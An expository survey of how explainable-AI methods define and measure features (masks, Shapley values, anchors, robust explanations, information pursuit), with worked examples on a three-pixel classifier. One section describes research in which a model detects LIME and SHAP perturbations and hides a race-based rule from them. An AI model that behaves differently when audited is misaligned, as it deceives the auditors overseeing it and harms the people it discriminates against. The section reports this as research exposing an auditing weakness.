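# What counts as a feature in explanations of AI models: masks, anchors, queries, concepts, directions and sets of inputs

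## Inputs, activations and the two meanings of "feature"

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that studies why models give the answers they do. Nearly all of its methods work by naming features, such as a patch of an X-ray, the words "not bad" in a film review, or a pattern of internal activity that goes with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have never settled on one meaning for "feature". Two methods can explain the same answer with lists of features that nobody can compare, because one lists pieces of an image and the other lists vectors.

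### A model small enough to check by hand

The simplest kind of model to explain is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, ..., xₙ). For an image, these are brightness values; for a loan applicant, they might be income, age and debt. Text is encoded with one number for each word or fragment of a word (a "token"). A large language model is also a classifier if we treat the next token as the class.

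A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation for that input, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion in which the activation at layer 0 is the input, each later activation is a function of the previous one, and the last is the model's output. An activation with m numbers is also a point in an m-dimensional space, the activation space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space.

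Now take images of three pixels, each black (1) or white (0). There are 2³ = 8 such images; let all eight be equally likely. The classifier answers 1 exactly when pixels 1 and 2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. Between input and output it has one "hidden" layer of two units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂),

and its output is the sum h₁ + h₂.

| Images (x₁x₂x₃) | h₁ | h₂ | Answer |
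|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010, 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110, 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first unit is above zero only when pixels 1 and 2 are both black, and the second only when both are white. Pixel 3 appears in neither formula. The hidden activation is a pair of numbers that takes three values across the eight images: (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0).

Other networks give the same eight answers. One of them computes 1 − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁), and its hidden units respond to a difference between the two pixels rather than to a match. Someone could tell the two networks apart by reading their activations, but not by comparing their answers to images.

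An explanation may cover a whole model or a single prediction. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argued for explaining single predictions, because a complex model has no short description overall but may have one close to a given input. In their example, a classifier of film reviews labels "This movie is not bad" positive. The explanation is the rule that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier labels it positive with probability at least 0.95, more or less whatever the other words are. The algorithm finds this rule by repeatedly replacing the other words and recording the classifier's labels, so it needs no access to the inside of the model.

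Mechanistic interpretability instead looks inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of a model's internal computations, including its activations and parameters, in relation to its behavior.

### What is represented, and what does the representing

The two approaches tend to use "feature" for different things, and mechanistic interpretability uses it for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes refers to an internal component of a model, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes to a property of an input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers distinguish the two by calling what a representation is about its content and the thing that carries that content its vehicle.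 On a car's fuel gauge, the needle's position is the vehicle and the fuel level in the tank is the content.

Distinguishing content from vehicle shows that researchers have been asking different questions. Some ask about content, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only which words tend to occur together. Others ask about vehicles, such as whether a given content is carried by one neuron or by a direction across many neurons. Answering either question leaves the other open. A vehicle can also have several parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a case in which two internal variables together represent whether two facial expressions are the same.

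A vehicle must also do more than correlate with a property, because an activation can hold information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. Joshi and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which the accuracy of such probes did not track how much the model's performance depended on the property.

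Published definitions use both meanings. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as content, "a human-interpretable input property that is encoded in LM activations". For example, given the token "dog", a language model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey of the field, defines features as the vehicle, which it takes to be directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts.

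Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, avoid this confusion by using three terms where most authors use one. A feature is a pattern in the data, such as "yellow". The feature vector φᵢ is the direction that encodes the pattern in a given layer. The feature activation fᵢ(x) is a single number for how strongly the pattern is present in input x. They assume that a layer's activation is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature activation: a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + ... . If "yellow" had the vector (1, 0) and "round" the vector (0, 1), an activation of (2, 0.5) would mean that "yellow" was strongly present and "round" weakly present.

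For a fuller inventory there is an appendix by Joshi and colleagues, which lists four uses within mechanistic interpretability alone:

- single neurons;
- linear directions;
- entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions;
- nodes of a circuit, meaning steps in the model's computation.

A neighboring field, causal representation learning, adds a fifth. Researchers there assume that hidden factors in the world generated the data, and ask whether a method can recover them. Joshi and colleagues attribute the differences to real disagreement about the right level at which to study a network, not to carelessness. They define a feature as any subspace of the representation space (such as a line or plane through its origin) and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything.

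Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A randomly chosen direction is a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition, but Barez and colleagues would count it only if it met both conditions. When the same survey discusses methods that score the parts of an input, it calls pixels and tokens "input features", using "feature" in its other sense.

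Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, define a feature most narrowly, as one unit of a sparse autoencoder, and treat how such units relate to human concepts as a question to investigate. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) defines a feature broadly, as any component that represents a model's internals in a way people can understand. Its examples range from directions to parts of a statistical model of the data.

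*Toy Models of Superposition*, an influential paper on how networks store more features than a layer has dimensions, already offered three working definitions of a feature in 2022, without expressing full confidence in any of them. A feature might be any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The third definition is a hybrid because it identifies properties of the input by the neurons that would represent them in a network that may not exist.

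The word "feature" is also ambiguous, though less so, in methods that don't examine the model's internals. In *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a feature is one coordinate xᵢ of the input, so "age" is a feature of every loan applicant. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a feature is a set of positions together with the values found there, so "age 41" is a feature of only some applicants. Asking what share of inputs have a feature, or what class those inputs tend to get, makes sense only under the second definition.

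### Measuring a feature

Every method has a feature space, the set of all features it can use in an explanation. This space can be a list of a dozen concepts that a doctor wrote down, or it can be enormous. For example, a review with ten different words satisfies 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules of the form "contains these words", counting the empty rule, and each additional distinct word doubles that number.

To compare features within such a space, suppose a classifier labels 500 of 1,000 film reviews positive. A certain phrase occurs in 200 of the reviews, and the classifier labels 180 of those positive.

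Precision is the probability that another input with the same feature gets the same class. For a positive review with the phrase, that is 180/200 = 0.9. Coverage is the share of inputs that have the feature, here 200/1,000 = 0.2. Raising one usually lowers the other. Yu and colleagues describe how each condition that a search adds to a rule shrinks the set of inputs that satisfy it, while the answers within that set become more uniform.

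A precision figure means little unless its author says whether it refers to the model's predicted class or the true class. Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model's answers with one another, whereas Wäldchen and colleagues use the true classes. If a classifier answers "positive" for every review containing a phrase, but only half of those reviews are actually positive, the phrase's precision is 1 by the first definition and 0.5 by the second.

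The choice of inputs matters as much, because the same feature can score well on one distribution and badly on another. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) takes the probability over the data distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues take it over altered copies of the single input they are explaining. For a photograph of a beagle, they kept some parts of the dog and superimposed another picture on the rest, which they concede is "quite unrealistic". Neither choice matters in the three-pixel example, because the eight images are equally likely and the classifier's answer is defined to be the true class.

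Entropy measures uncertainty about the class before anyone has seen a feature. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. Half of the 1,000 reviews are positive, so their class entropy is H(0.5) = 1 bit. The three-pixel classifier has four images in each class, so the class entropy there is also 1 bit.

Mutual information is how much knowing the feature reduces that uncertainty. Among the 200 reviews with the phrase, the entropy is H(0.9) = 0.469 bits, so the reduction is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Wäldchen and colleagues define mutual information this way for a feature that is present in the input. The textbook definition also averages over inputs that lack the feature. The other 800 reviews, 320 of them positive, have an entropy of H(0.4) = 0.971 bits, so the average reduction is only 1 − (0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.971) = 0.129 bits.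 Both figures are correct, and the second is lower because the phrase, though informative where it occurs, appears in only 200 of the 1,000 reviews.

The same increase in precision adds more information when precision is already high. Raising precision from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the entropy by about 0.0003 bits, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 lowers it by 0.08 bits. For this reason, Wäldchen and colleagues prefer to state their results in terms of precision.

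### Where the definitions part

With only eight images, running the classifier on each one gives the exact precision of any feature. A real image classifier has more possible inputs than anyone could run. Wäldchen and colleagues note that formal methods need exponential time to guarantee useful properties of a neural network, while the popular methods rely on heuristics and guarantee nothing. A proof can start from a feature like "has these values at these pixels" because it is an exact condition, but it can use "looks striped" only after somebody decides which images count.

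Researchers disagree about whether a model has one correct set of features. Some write as though it does, and treat the discovery of rival sets as a sign that their tools are still poor. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because biologists describe the same organism as cells, as organs and as molecules, and no single description is the true one. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which sets of features their evidence cannot distinguish, and to claim no more than that.

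The remaining difficulty is size, because a definition that works perfectly on three pixels can be useless on a language model. Finding rules like the one that explained "not bad" requires a new batch of model runs for every candidate, and Yu and colleagues report that one explanation can take several hours in certain settings. They cut the number of samples by 87 percent on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by reusing rules from earlier inputs. Sparse autoencoders have been applied to larger models. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic trained one with about 34 million units on activations from the middle of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. But as Ronge and colleagues relate, the company's researchers believed that 34 million was still orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, though they gave no precise account of what a complete set would be.

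## Features as parts of the input: pixels, patches and masks

In the simplest definition, a feature is a part of the input, such as some pixels of a photograph, some words of a question or one field of a loan application. A mask is a choice of which parts to show the model and which to hide. The parts exist before anyone trains a model, and anyone can look at them. Researchers can use the same pixels to compare two unrelated classifiers without examining the internals of either one.

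Such explanations are also easy to check, because anyone can hide a region that supposedly matters and run the model again. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, did this with a photograph of a truck. An earlier method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring it raised the classifier's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

Hiding pixels is difficult because a network that takes 50,000 pixel values has no way to mark one as unknown. Hidden pixels still need values, and the explanation can change with the values chosen.

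### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi's method gives every pixel u a number m(u) between 0 (hidden) and 1 (shown). They tried three fill-ins for hidden pixels: an average color, random noise, and a heavily blurred copy of the image itself. Write x(m) for the filled-in image and f(x(m)) for the classifier's score for the class in question. The search can run in either direction:

- Deletion: minimize λ Σ(1 − m(u)) + f(x(m)), to find a small region whose removal makes the score collapse.
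- Preservation: minimize λ Σ m(u) − f(x(m)), to find a small region that keeps the score high by itself.

The constant λ sets the penalty for each pixel deleted or kept. A deletion search starts with a circle in the middle of the image, just large enough that blurring it removes about 99 percent of the score. Gradient descent then adjusts all the m(u) together over 300 steps to lower the total.

For a picture labeled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask fell on a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi manually covered each object and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. The training images for that class seem to contain more spoons than jars.

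An unconstrained search often produces a useless mask. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole intact but added sharp marks to the sky, because those patterns happened to disrupt the network's output. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask that they enlarged to the size of the image, penalized differences between neighboring pixels in the mask, and shifted the image slightly at random during the search. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many such methods in one notation, calls these additions "optimization tricks" and says they make the explanations visually compelling. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi replaced the penalty λ with a fixed area. They looked for the best smooth mask of each size, then took the smallest one that reached a chosen score.

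Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, began with a definition of what the search should find. Keep the input's values on a set S of positions and draw all the others from a fixed distribution, which gives a random input y. The distortion of S is the expected change in the model's score,

D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²],

and R(ε) is the size of the smallest S whose distortion is at most ε. The names come from data compression, where a smaller file means more damage to the picture.

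The three-pixel classifier answers 1 when pixels 1 and 2 are equal, so it answers 1 for the image 110. Four images have the same pixel 1 as 110, and two of them get the answer 1, so the mask {1} explains this answer with precision 1/2 and distortion 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both images that match 110 in pixels 1 and 2 get the answer 1, so the mask {1, 2} has precision 1 and distortion 0. R(ε) is 2 for every ε below 1/4. It drops to 0 at ε = 1/4, because showing no pixels gives the same distortion as showing pixel 1 alone.

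Finding the smallest set exactly is too hard for large inputs, so Macdonald and colleagues also give each position a weight between 0 and 1 and minimize distortion plus λ times the sum of the weights. They fill in with Gaussian noise that has the mean and variance of the training images. They treat the activations as Gaussian at every layer and calculate how the mean and variance change from one layer to the next, which avoids running the network on thousands of noisy copies.

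For a handwritten 6, the method highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes it from a 0 or an 8. The method was compared with others by starting from noise and restoring the original pixels in the order each method ranked them. Its ranking brought the score back fastest on handwritten digits, but on color photographs it was fastest only for the first few pixels. The method minimizes almost exactly what this test measures, so doing well on the test doesn't prove that the chosen pixels explain anything.

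### Dividing the credit

A mask sorts parts into two groups, whereas Shapley values give each part a number. They come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n parts of the input, and v(S) is the model's average output when it sees only the parts in S. Reveal the parts one at a time, in random order, and note how much v changes when part i appears. The Shapley value of part i is its average change over all orders:

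φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S without i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S.

The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties: the values add up to the total change in output, interchangeable parts get equal values, a part that never changes the output gets zero, and each part's value in a sum of two games is the sum of its values in the two games.

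For the image 110, v is 1 when pixels 1 and 2 are both visible and 1/2 otherwise. Revealing pixel 1 raises v by 1/2 in the three orders where pixel 2 is revealed first, and by 0 in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/4. Pixel 2 also gets 1/4 and pixel 3 gets 0. These values sum to 1/2, the amount by which revealing the whole image raises v.

These numbers don't show that pixel 1 is useless without pixel 2. A different model that outputs the average of the two pixels would also get 1/4, 1/4 and 0 for this image, even though each of the two pixels helps it separately. Masks distinguish the two models, because showing only pixel 1 raises the second model's average output to 3/4 but leaves the first model's at 1/2.

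RISE, one of the methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), scores a part by averaging the model's output over random masks that leave that part visible. If each pixel is visible half the time, the scores for the input 110 are 3/4, 3/4 and 5/8. Pixel 3 does nothing, but it still gets 5/8 because some of the masks that show it also show the other two pixels. RISE scores are therefore mostly informative when compared with each other, whereas a Shapley value of zero is informative by itself.

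An input with n parts has 2ⁿ masks, so computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for a photograph. SHAP, a widely used package, estimates them from a sample of masks. LIME, an older method, makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the parts to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Both need only the model's outputs. Mask optimization usually needs gradients too, which restricts it to differentiable models.

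### What goes into the hidden positions

Ideally, the hidden values would come from real inputs that share the visible values. That is possible with eight images. But Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a region large enough to indicate the class will hardly ever occur twice in a collection of photographs, so researchers have to fill in the hidden values another way.

The choice of fill-in matters even with three pixels, as the table below shows for the image 110. Gray means a value of 0.5, which no image in the data contains. The first network has hidden units h₁ and h₂, and the second network computes 1 − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁).

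| Fill-in for hidden pixels | Output, nothing shown | Output, pixel 1 shown | Output, pixels 1 and 2 shown | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random black or white | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gray, first network | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Gray, second network | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Filling with black or with white makes it look as if no pixel matters, because an all-black or all-white image already gets the answer 1. Random filling is exactly right here only because the three pixels are independent.

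Because pixels in photographs are not independent, filling the unselected pixels with random noise can create features that the photograph doesn't contain. Suppose someone keeps a cat-shaped region of a completely black picture and fills the rest with noise. The cat's outline becomes visible, and a classifier may well label the result "cat". *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) shows this happening with a photograph of a bird. Four versions of the rate-distortion search each produced a mask shaped like a bird's head that was not in the photograph. Such a mask does very well on the pixel-restoring test, so the test can give high scores to methods that create features missing from the input.

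A generative model can instead fill the masked region with realistic content, but it may restore what the mask removed. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a faulty classifier that recognizes ships by the water around them. If the mask keeps only the ship, the generator adds water, because ships in its training data are always on water. The classifier then outputs "ship", and the explanation wrongly attributes this output to the ship itself. Filling the region with noise ignores real correlations, while using a generator can reproduce accidental ones from the dataset. The generator's error is harder to notice because the generator and the classifier often learned from the same images.

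Plain placeholders such as black patches cause a simpler problem by biasing the model's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied this bias in medical models in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A classifier correctly found a tumor in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumor was still visible. The errors leaned consistently toward "healthy". The researchers measure the bias by how much the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when each part of every input has a fixed chance of being hidden.

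Previous remedies included more realistic fill-ins, retraining on masked inputs and changes to the network's design. Sridhar and colleagues correct only the output. They replace the list of class scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that masked inputs tend to get the class that the model gave the intact input. For two classes, that means fitting six numbers. The correction often matched or beat retraining, and it also worked on medical exam questions given to Llama 3.1, where a placeholder word replaced the hidden words. The explanation then describes the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one in use.

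Some networks don't need a fill-in. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so a researcher can leave some out. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still classified images with missing patches correctly, while ResNet-50, a network that needs a full grid of pixels, gave plausible but wrong answers to the masked versions. The brain-scan classifier was also a vision transformer, but it didn't benefit from this design because its patches were blacked out rather than dropped.

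Another solution is to train the model on partial inputs from the start, so that the explanation uses only the kind of input the model has learned to handle. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta did this for the game Connect Four by hiding the colors of random pieces during training. Their agent, trained with up to half the colors hidden, won 66 percent of its games against a standard search program, compared with 94 percent for an agent trained on full boards. Connect Four suits the method unusually well because a random arrangement of pieces can be a legal position, while random pixels almost never make a photograph.

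### Hiding a bias from the explanation

The two gray rows of the table come from networks that agree on all eight images. Their explanations differ only because gray pixels never occur in the data, so the data don't determine how a network should respond to them. Someone can exploit this to produce a misleading explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did so with COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. They built a classifier that predicted risk from race alone, then trained a detector to tell real defendants' records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP generates. The final model used the racist rule on records the detector classified as real, and a harmless rule, based on a made-up column unrelated to race, on everything else.

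LIME ranked the made-up column as the most important feature for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP ranked a feature other than race first for 84 percent of them. On real records, the model built to fool LIME matched the racist rule every time, and the one built to fool SHAP matched it 91 percent of the time. An auditor who relied on either tool would have passed a model that discriminated by race.

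Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the detector. When it couldn't distinguish altered records from real ones, both tools again ranked race as the top feature. Better fill-ins therefore protect against this manipulation as well as making explanations more accurate.

### Parts that are not pixels

The parts need not be single pixels, which are often a poor choice. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that sets of pixels that suffice for a classification can be highly fragmented. It therefore uses superpixels, which are groups of neighboring pixels with similar colors, and keeps a superpixel if enough of its pixels score highly. A common way to make superpixels is to cluster pixels by five numbers, three for color and two for position. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), this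 reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred units while preserving the outlines of objects. But the clustering doesn't take the classifier into account, so a superpixel may combine something the classifier uses with something it doesn't.

Explaining a model that reads both images and text requires a unit for each. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate Shapley values for single tokens of the question but for whole groups of image patches, since an image can take up more than a thousand tokens and would otherwise outweigh the text. They hide a part by blocking the model's attention to it. Unusually, their v(S) measures how far the parts left unhidden pull the answer toward the one the model would give from the text alone, such as "yellow" for the color of a banana that is visibly not yellow. Across nine models, accuracy on a benchmark for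 this kind of error was 96 percent for the tenth of answers that the text pulled least and 15 percent for the tenth it pulled most. These figures are good evidence that values for parts of an input can track something real in a modern model.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that sorting a continuous table column such as age into ranges can substantially change SHAP's results for the same trained classifier. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) confirms this for most individual cases, even though the predicted class changed in only 0.8 to 5.8 percent of cases. The columns' order of importance barely changed, so a ranking is safer to report than the values it is based on.

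The units can also be new coordinates for the whole input. In the three-pixel example, we can replace pixels 1 and 2 with their average and their difference. The difference is 0 for the image 110, and every image with a difference of 0 gets the answer 1. Fixing the difference therefore guarantees the answer, as fixing both pixels does, but with twice the coverage. Half of all images have a difference of 0, while a quarter match 110 on the mask {1, 2}.

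*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced CartoonX, which runs the rate-distortion search on wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. The simplest wavelet transform takes averages and differences of neighboring pixels at many scales. A few coarse coefficients can cover a large area with a smooth blur, while sharp detail takes many fine ones. Since the search penalizes each coefficient it keeps, detail survives only where the classifier's decision depends on it. For a photograph of a basketball player, the crowd became a blur while the player and the basket remained. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) applies the same approach to audio and to simulations of urban environments.

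CartoonX is most interesting when it is used to explain a classifier's mistakes. One classifier labeled an image of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the explanation seemed to show a man holding a baby. That might be why the classifier chose the wrong label, or the baby might be an artifact like the bird's head.

In a later paper from the same group, *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) use shearlets, which resemble wavelets but come in elongated shapes at many angles and so describe edges more efficiently. They prove that masking the shearlet coefficients of a continuous image cannot create a new edge, and prove a similar result for wavelets. A baby in such an explanation must therefore consist mostly of edges that were already in the photograph, with some edges left out. The theorem covers the picture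 the reader sees, but not the noisy versions the classifier receives during the search.

Real images are made of pixels, so the researchers also counted the new edges in explanations of 500 photographs. Unconstrained pixel masks produced a great many, including the outline of an entire barn. Smooth pixel masks produced almost none, and ShearletX, the shearlet method, produced slightly more. But a smooth mask can't separate fine detail from what is next to it, while ShearletX could show a harp without the child playing it. ShearletX takes about five times as long as a smooth pixel mask.

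## Features as rules and questions: anchors and queries

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that scores for parts of an input have unclear coverage, because they describe the model near one input without showing how far from that input they still apply. In their example, a heat map highlights the word "not" in a film review that a classifier labels positive. A reader could easily conclude that "not" makes reviews positive in general, which would be wrong for reviews that contain "not good".

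A rule avoids this problem. The earlier rule about "not" and "bad" shows which words matter and also which other reviews the explanation applies to, namely those that contain both words. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who saw such rules predicted a model's answers to new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none.

A few rules can cover most of a model's inputs. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used an earlier version of the method to explain ensembles of 400 decision trees. Two rules covered 65 percent of the inputs for a model of people's incomes, and another two covered 81 percent for a model of hospital readmissions. Rules also exposed a bad question-answering model. For one photograph, it answered "banana" to about 95 percent of questions containing the word "What".

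### Building a rule one condition at a time

The anchors algorithm explains an answer f(x) by testing rules on altered copies of x, drawn from a distribution D. A rule A is a set of conditions that are all true of x, and the algorithm measures its precision, prec(A), and its coverage over these copies. The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, usually 0.95. The best anchor is the one with the largest coverage. Without this preference, the problem would be trivial, because a rule that lists every value of x has perfect precision but applies only to x.

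For the three-pixel image 110, with D uniform over the eight images, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pixel 1 is black | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 are both black | 1 | 1/4 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 are black, pixel 3 is white | 1 | 1/8 |

The simplest search starts with no conditions. In each round it tries adding each remaining condition in turn, keeps the one that gives the highest precision, and stops once the precision reaches τ. On 110 this can go wrong in the first round, since all three single-pixel conditions have precision 1/2. If the search picks pixel 3, it ends with the last rule in the table, which has half the coverage of the best anchor. The full algorithm therefore keeps several of the best rules after each round (a "beam search"). If it keeps two rules, at least one mentions pixel 1 or pixel 2, and the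 next round finds the best anchor.

The algorithm estimates precision by running the model on samples from D. Some candidate rules need many samples and others only a few, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates. At each step, the algorithm takes one more sample for the rule with the best average so far and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the first rule's lower bound exceeds the second's upper bound, or falls short of it by less than a small tolerance. Without the tolerance, a tie like the one between the three pixels would keep it sampling forever.

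The chosen bounds are tight for precisions close to 1, so they require far fewer samples. For a single rule fixed in advance, 59 samples without a change of answer are enough for 95 percent confidence that its precision is at least 0.95. Hoeffding's inequality, which the 2016 version used, would require 600. A real search needs more than 59 because it checks many rules many times.

Even so, Yu and colleagues needed an average of 513 seconds to explain one of Llama 3's labels for a film review, with rules averaging 4.3 words. Their faster version stores half-finished rules with a precision of about 0.8. For a new review, it retrieves the rule from a similar review, replaces each word in the rule with the closest word in the new review, and adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95. This took 59 seconds, but the rules grew to 5.4 words.

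### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm guarantees that P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is the target precision and users choose δ. The probability is over the random samples the algorithm draws. Yu and colleagues report using δ = 0.6, which by this definition guarantees only a 0.4 probability of reaching the target precision.

The rest of the guarantee depends on D, so a rule with a precision of 0.95 on altered copies could do much worse on real inputs. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values in the rule's columns and fill the other columns from a real row, which could combine "never married" with the rest of a married person's record. For text, they replace words with similar words that are the same part of speech.

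Users of the published software may get a different D without noticing. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explain in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the default setting replaces each word with the placeholder "UNK" with probability 1/2. This can produce meaningless sentences, which may mislead the classifier. The default also makes coverage hard to interpret. Because each word survives with probability 1/2, any rule with four distinct words that each occur once has a coverage of 1/16 among the altered copies, even if no other review contains all four.

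Lopardo and colleagues also worked out which words the algorithm selects for a linear classifier. Their classifier multiplies each word's weight by a measure of the word's rarity, adds up the products for all words in the text, and predicts "positive" if the total is above a threshold. They studied an idealized algorithm that checks every possible rule and selects the shortest one that is precise enough, breaking ties by precision. Under mild conditions, this algorithm uses only words that push the classifier toward the predicted class, and it adds them in order of their contribution, largest first.

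In a made-up review of three words, "great" contributes 3, "fine" contributes 1 and "slow" contributes −2. The total is 2, which is above the threshold of 0, so the answer is positive. If we fix "great" and keep each of the other words with probability 1/2, the total is always positive, so the precision is 1. Fixing "fine" instead gives a precision of 3/4, and fixing "slow" gives 1/2, so the anchor is "great".

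Tests with real linear classifiers of reviews supported the result, although the actual software doesn't always return the best rule. When the classifier is very confident, many short rules are precise enough and the software picks one at random, so two runs on the same review can produce different anchors.

### Rules without exceptions

A precision of 0.95 allows exceptions, and someone looking for them may find them quickly. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) allow no exceptions within a stated range of changes. Language models represent each word as a vector. For every word outside the explanation, La Malfa and colleagues take the k words whose vectors are closest to that word's vector and draw the smallest box that contains all of those vectors. A set of words E is a robust explanation if the classifier gives the same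 answer wherever the other words' vectors move within their boxes. The aim is to find the shortest such E.

Their search uses a verifier, a program that either proves that a proposed set of words is robust or returns a counterexample. Each counterexample changes some words, and a robust explanation has to include at least one of them, or the same counterexample would still apply. The next proposal is the smallest set that includes a changed word from every counterexample so far. The search ends when the verifier proves that the proposed set is robust.

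A robust explanation has precision 1 under any distribution that stays inside the boxes, but high precision doesn't guarantee robustness. La Malfa and colleagues checked anchors for small sentiment classifiers. On film reviews, anchors for one network had an average precision of 0.996, but only 12.5 percent were robust. For a second network, the average precision was 0.995 and none were robust. On tweets, the robust shares were 7.5 and 5.4 percent.

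These figures may overstate the problem, because a box contains many points that aren't the vector of any word, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The counterexamples still show that sampling can miss failures that a targeted search finds. La Malfa and colleagues can also repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it robust.

The method can also detect bias. If every robust explanation includes a particular word, then changing that word alone can change the answer. In one short review, the word was part of the name of the film's hero, Austin Powers, which shouldn't affect whether the review counts as positive.

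The allowed changes need careful limits. When La Malfa and colleagues let every word's vector move by up to 0.1 in any direction, the shortest robust explanation for one ten-word review was the entire review. Their experiments used small networks and 40 texts of at most 100 words each. Ribeiro's algorithm needs only a model's answers, so it works on language models far too large for these verifiers.

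### Asking the most informative question

Anchors describe an existing model. Another approach is to build a classifier that receives only the answers to a list of questions about the input. Its explanation is then the questions used and their answers, and no other information about the input can have influenced the result.

Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced a procedure for choosing the questions, Information Pursuit, in 1996 for tracking roads in satellite images. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, turned it into a general method of explanation. The user supplies a list Q of queries, each of which is a function q that gives an answer q(x) for every input x. The procedure then has three steps:

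1. Ask the query whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the class the most, given all the answers so far. In symbols, choose q to maximize I(q(X); Y | answers so far), where Y is the class and I is mutual information averaged over the possible answers.
2. Update the probability of each class.
3. Stop when one class has a probability of at least 1 − ε, or when no remaining query is informative. Otherwise, return to step 1.

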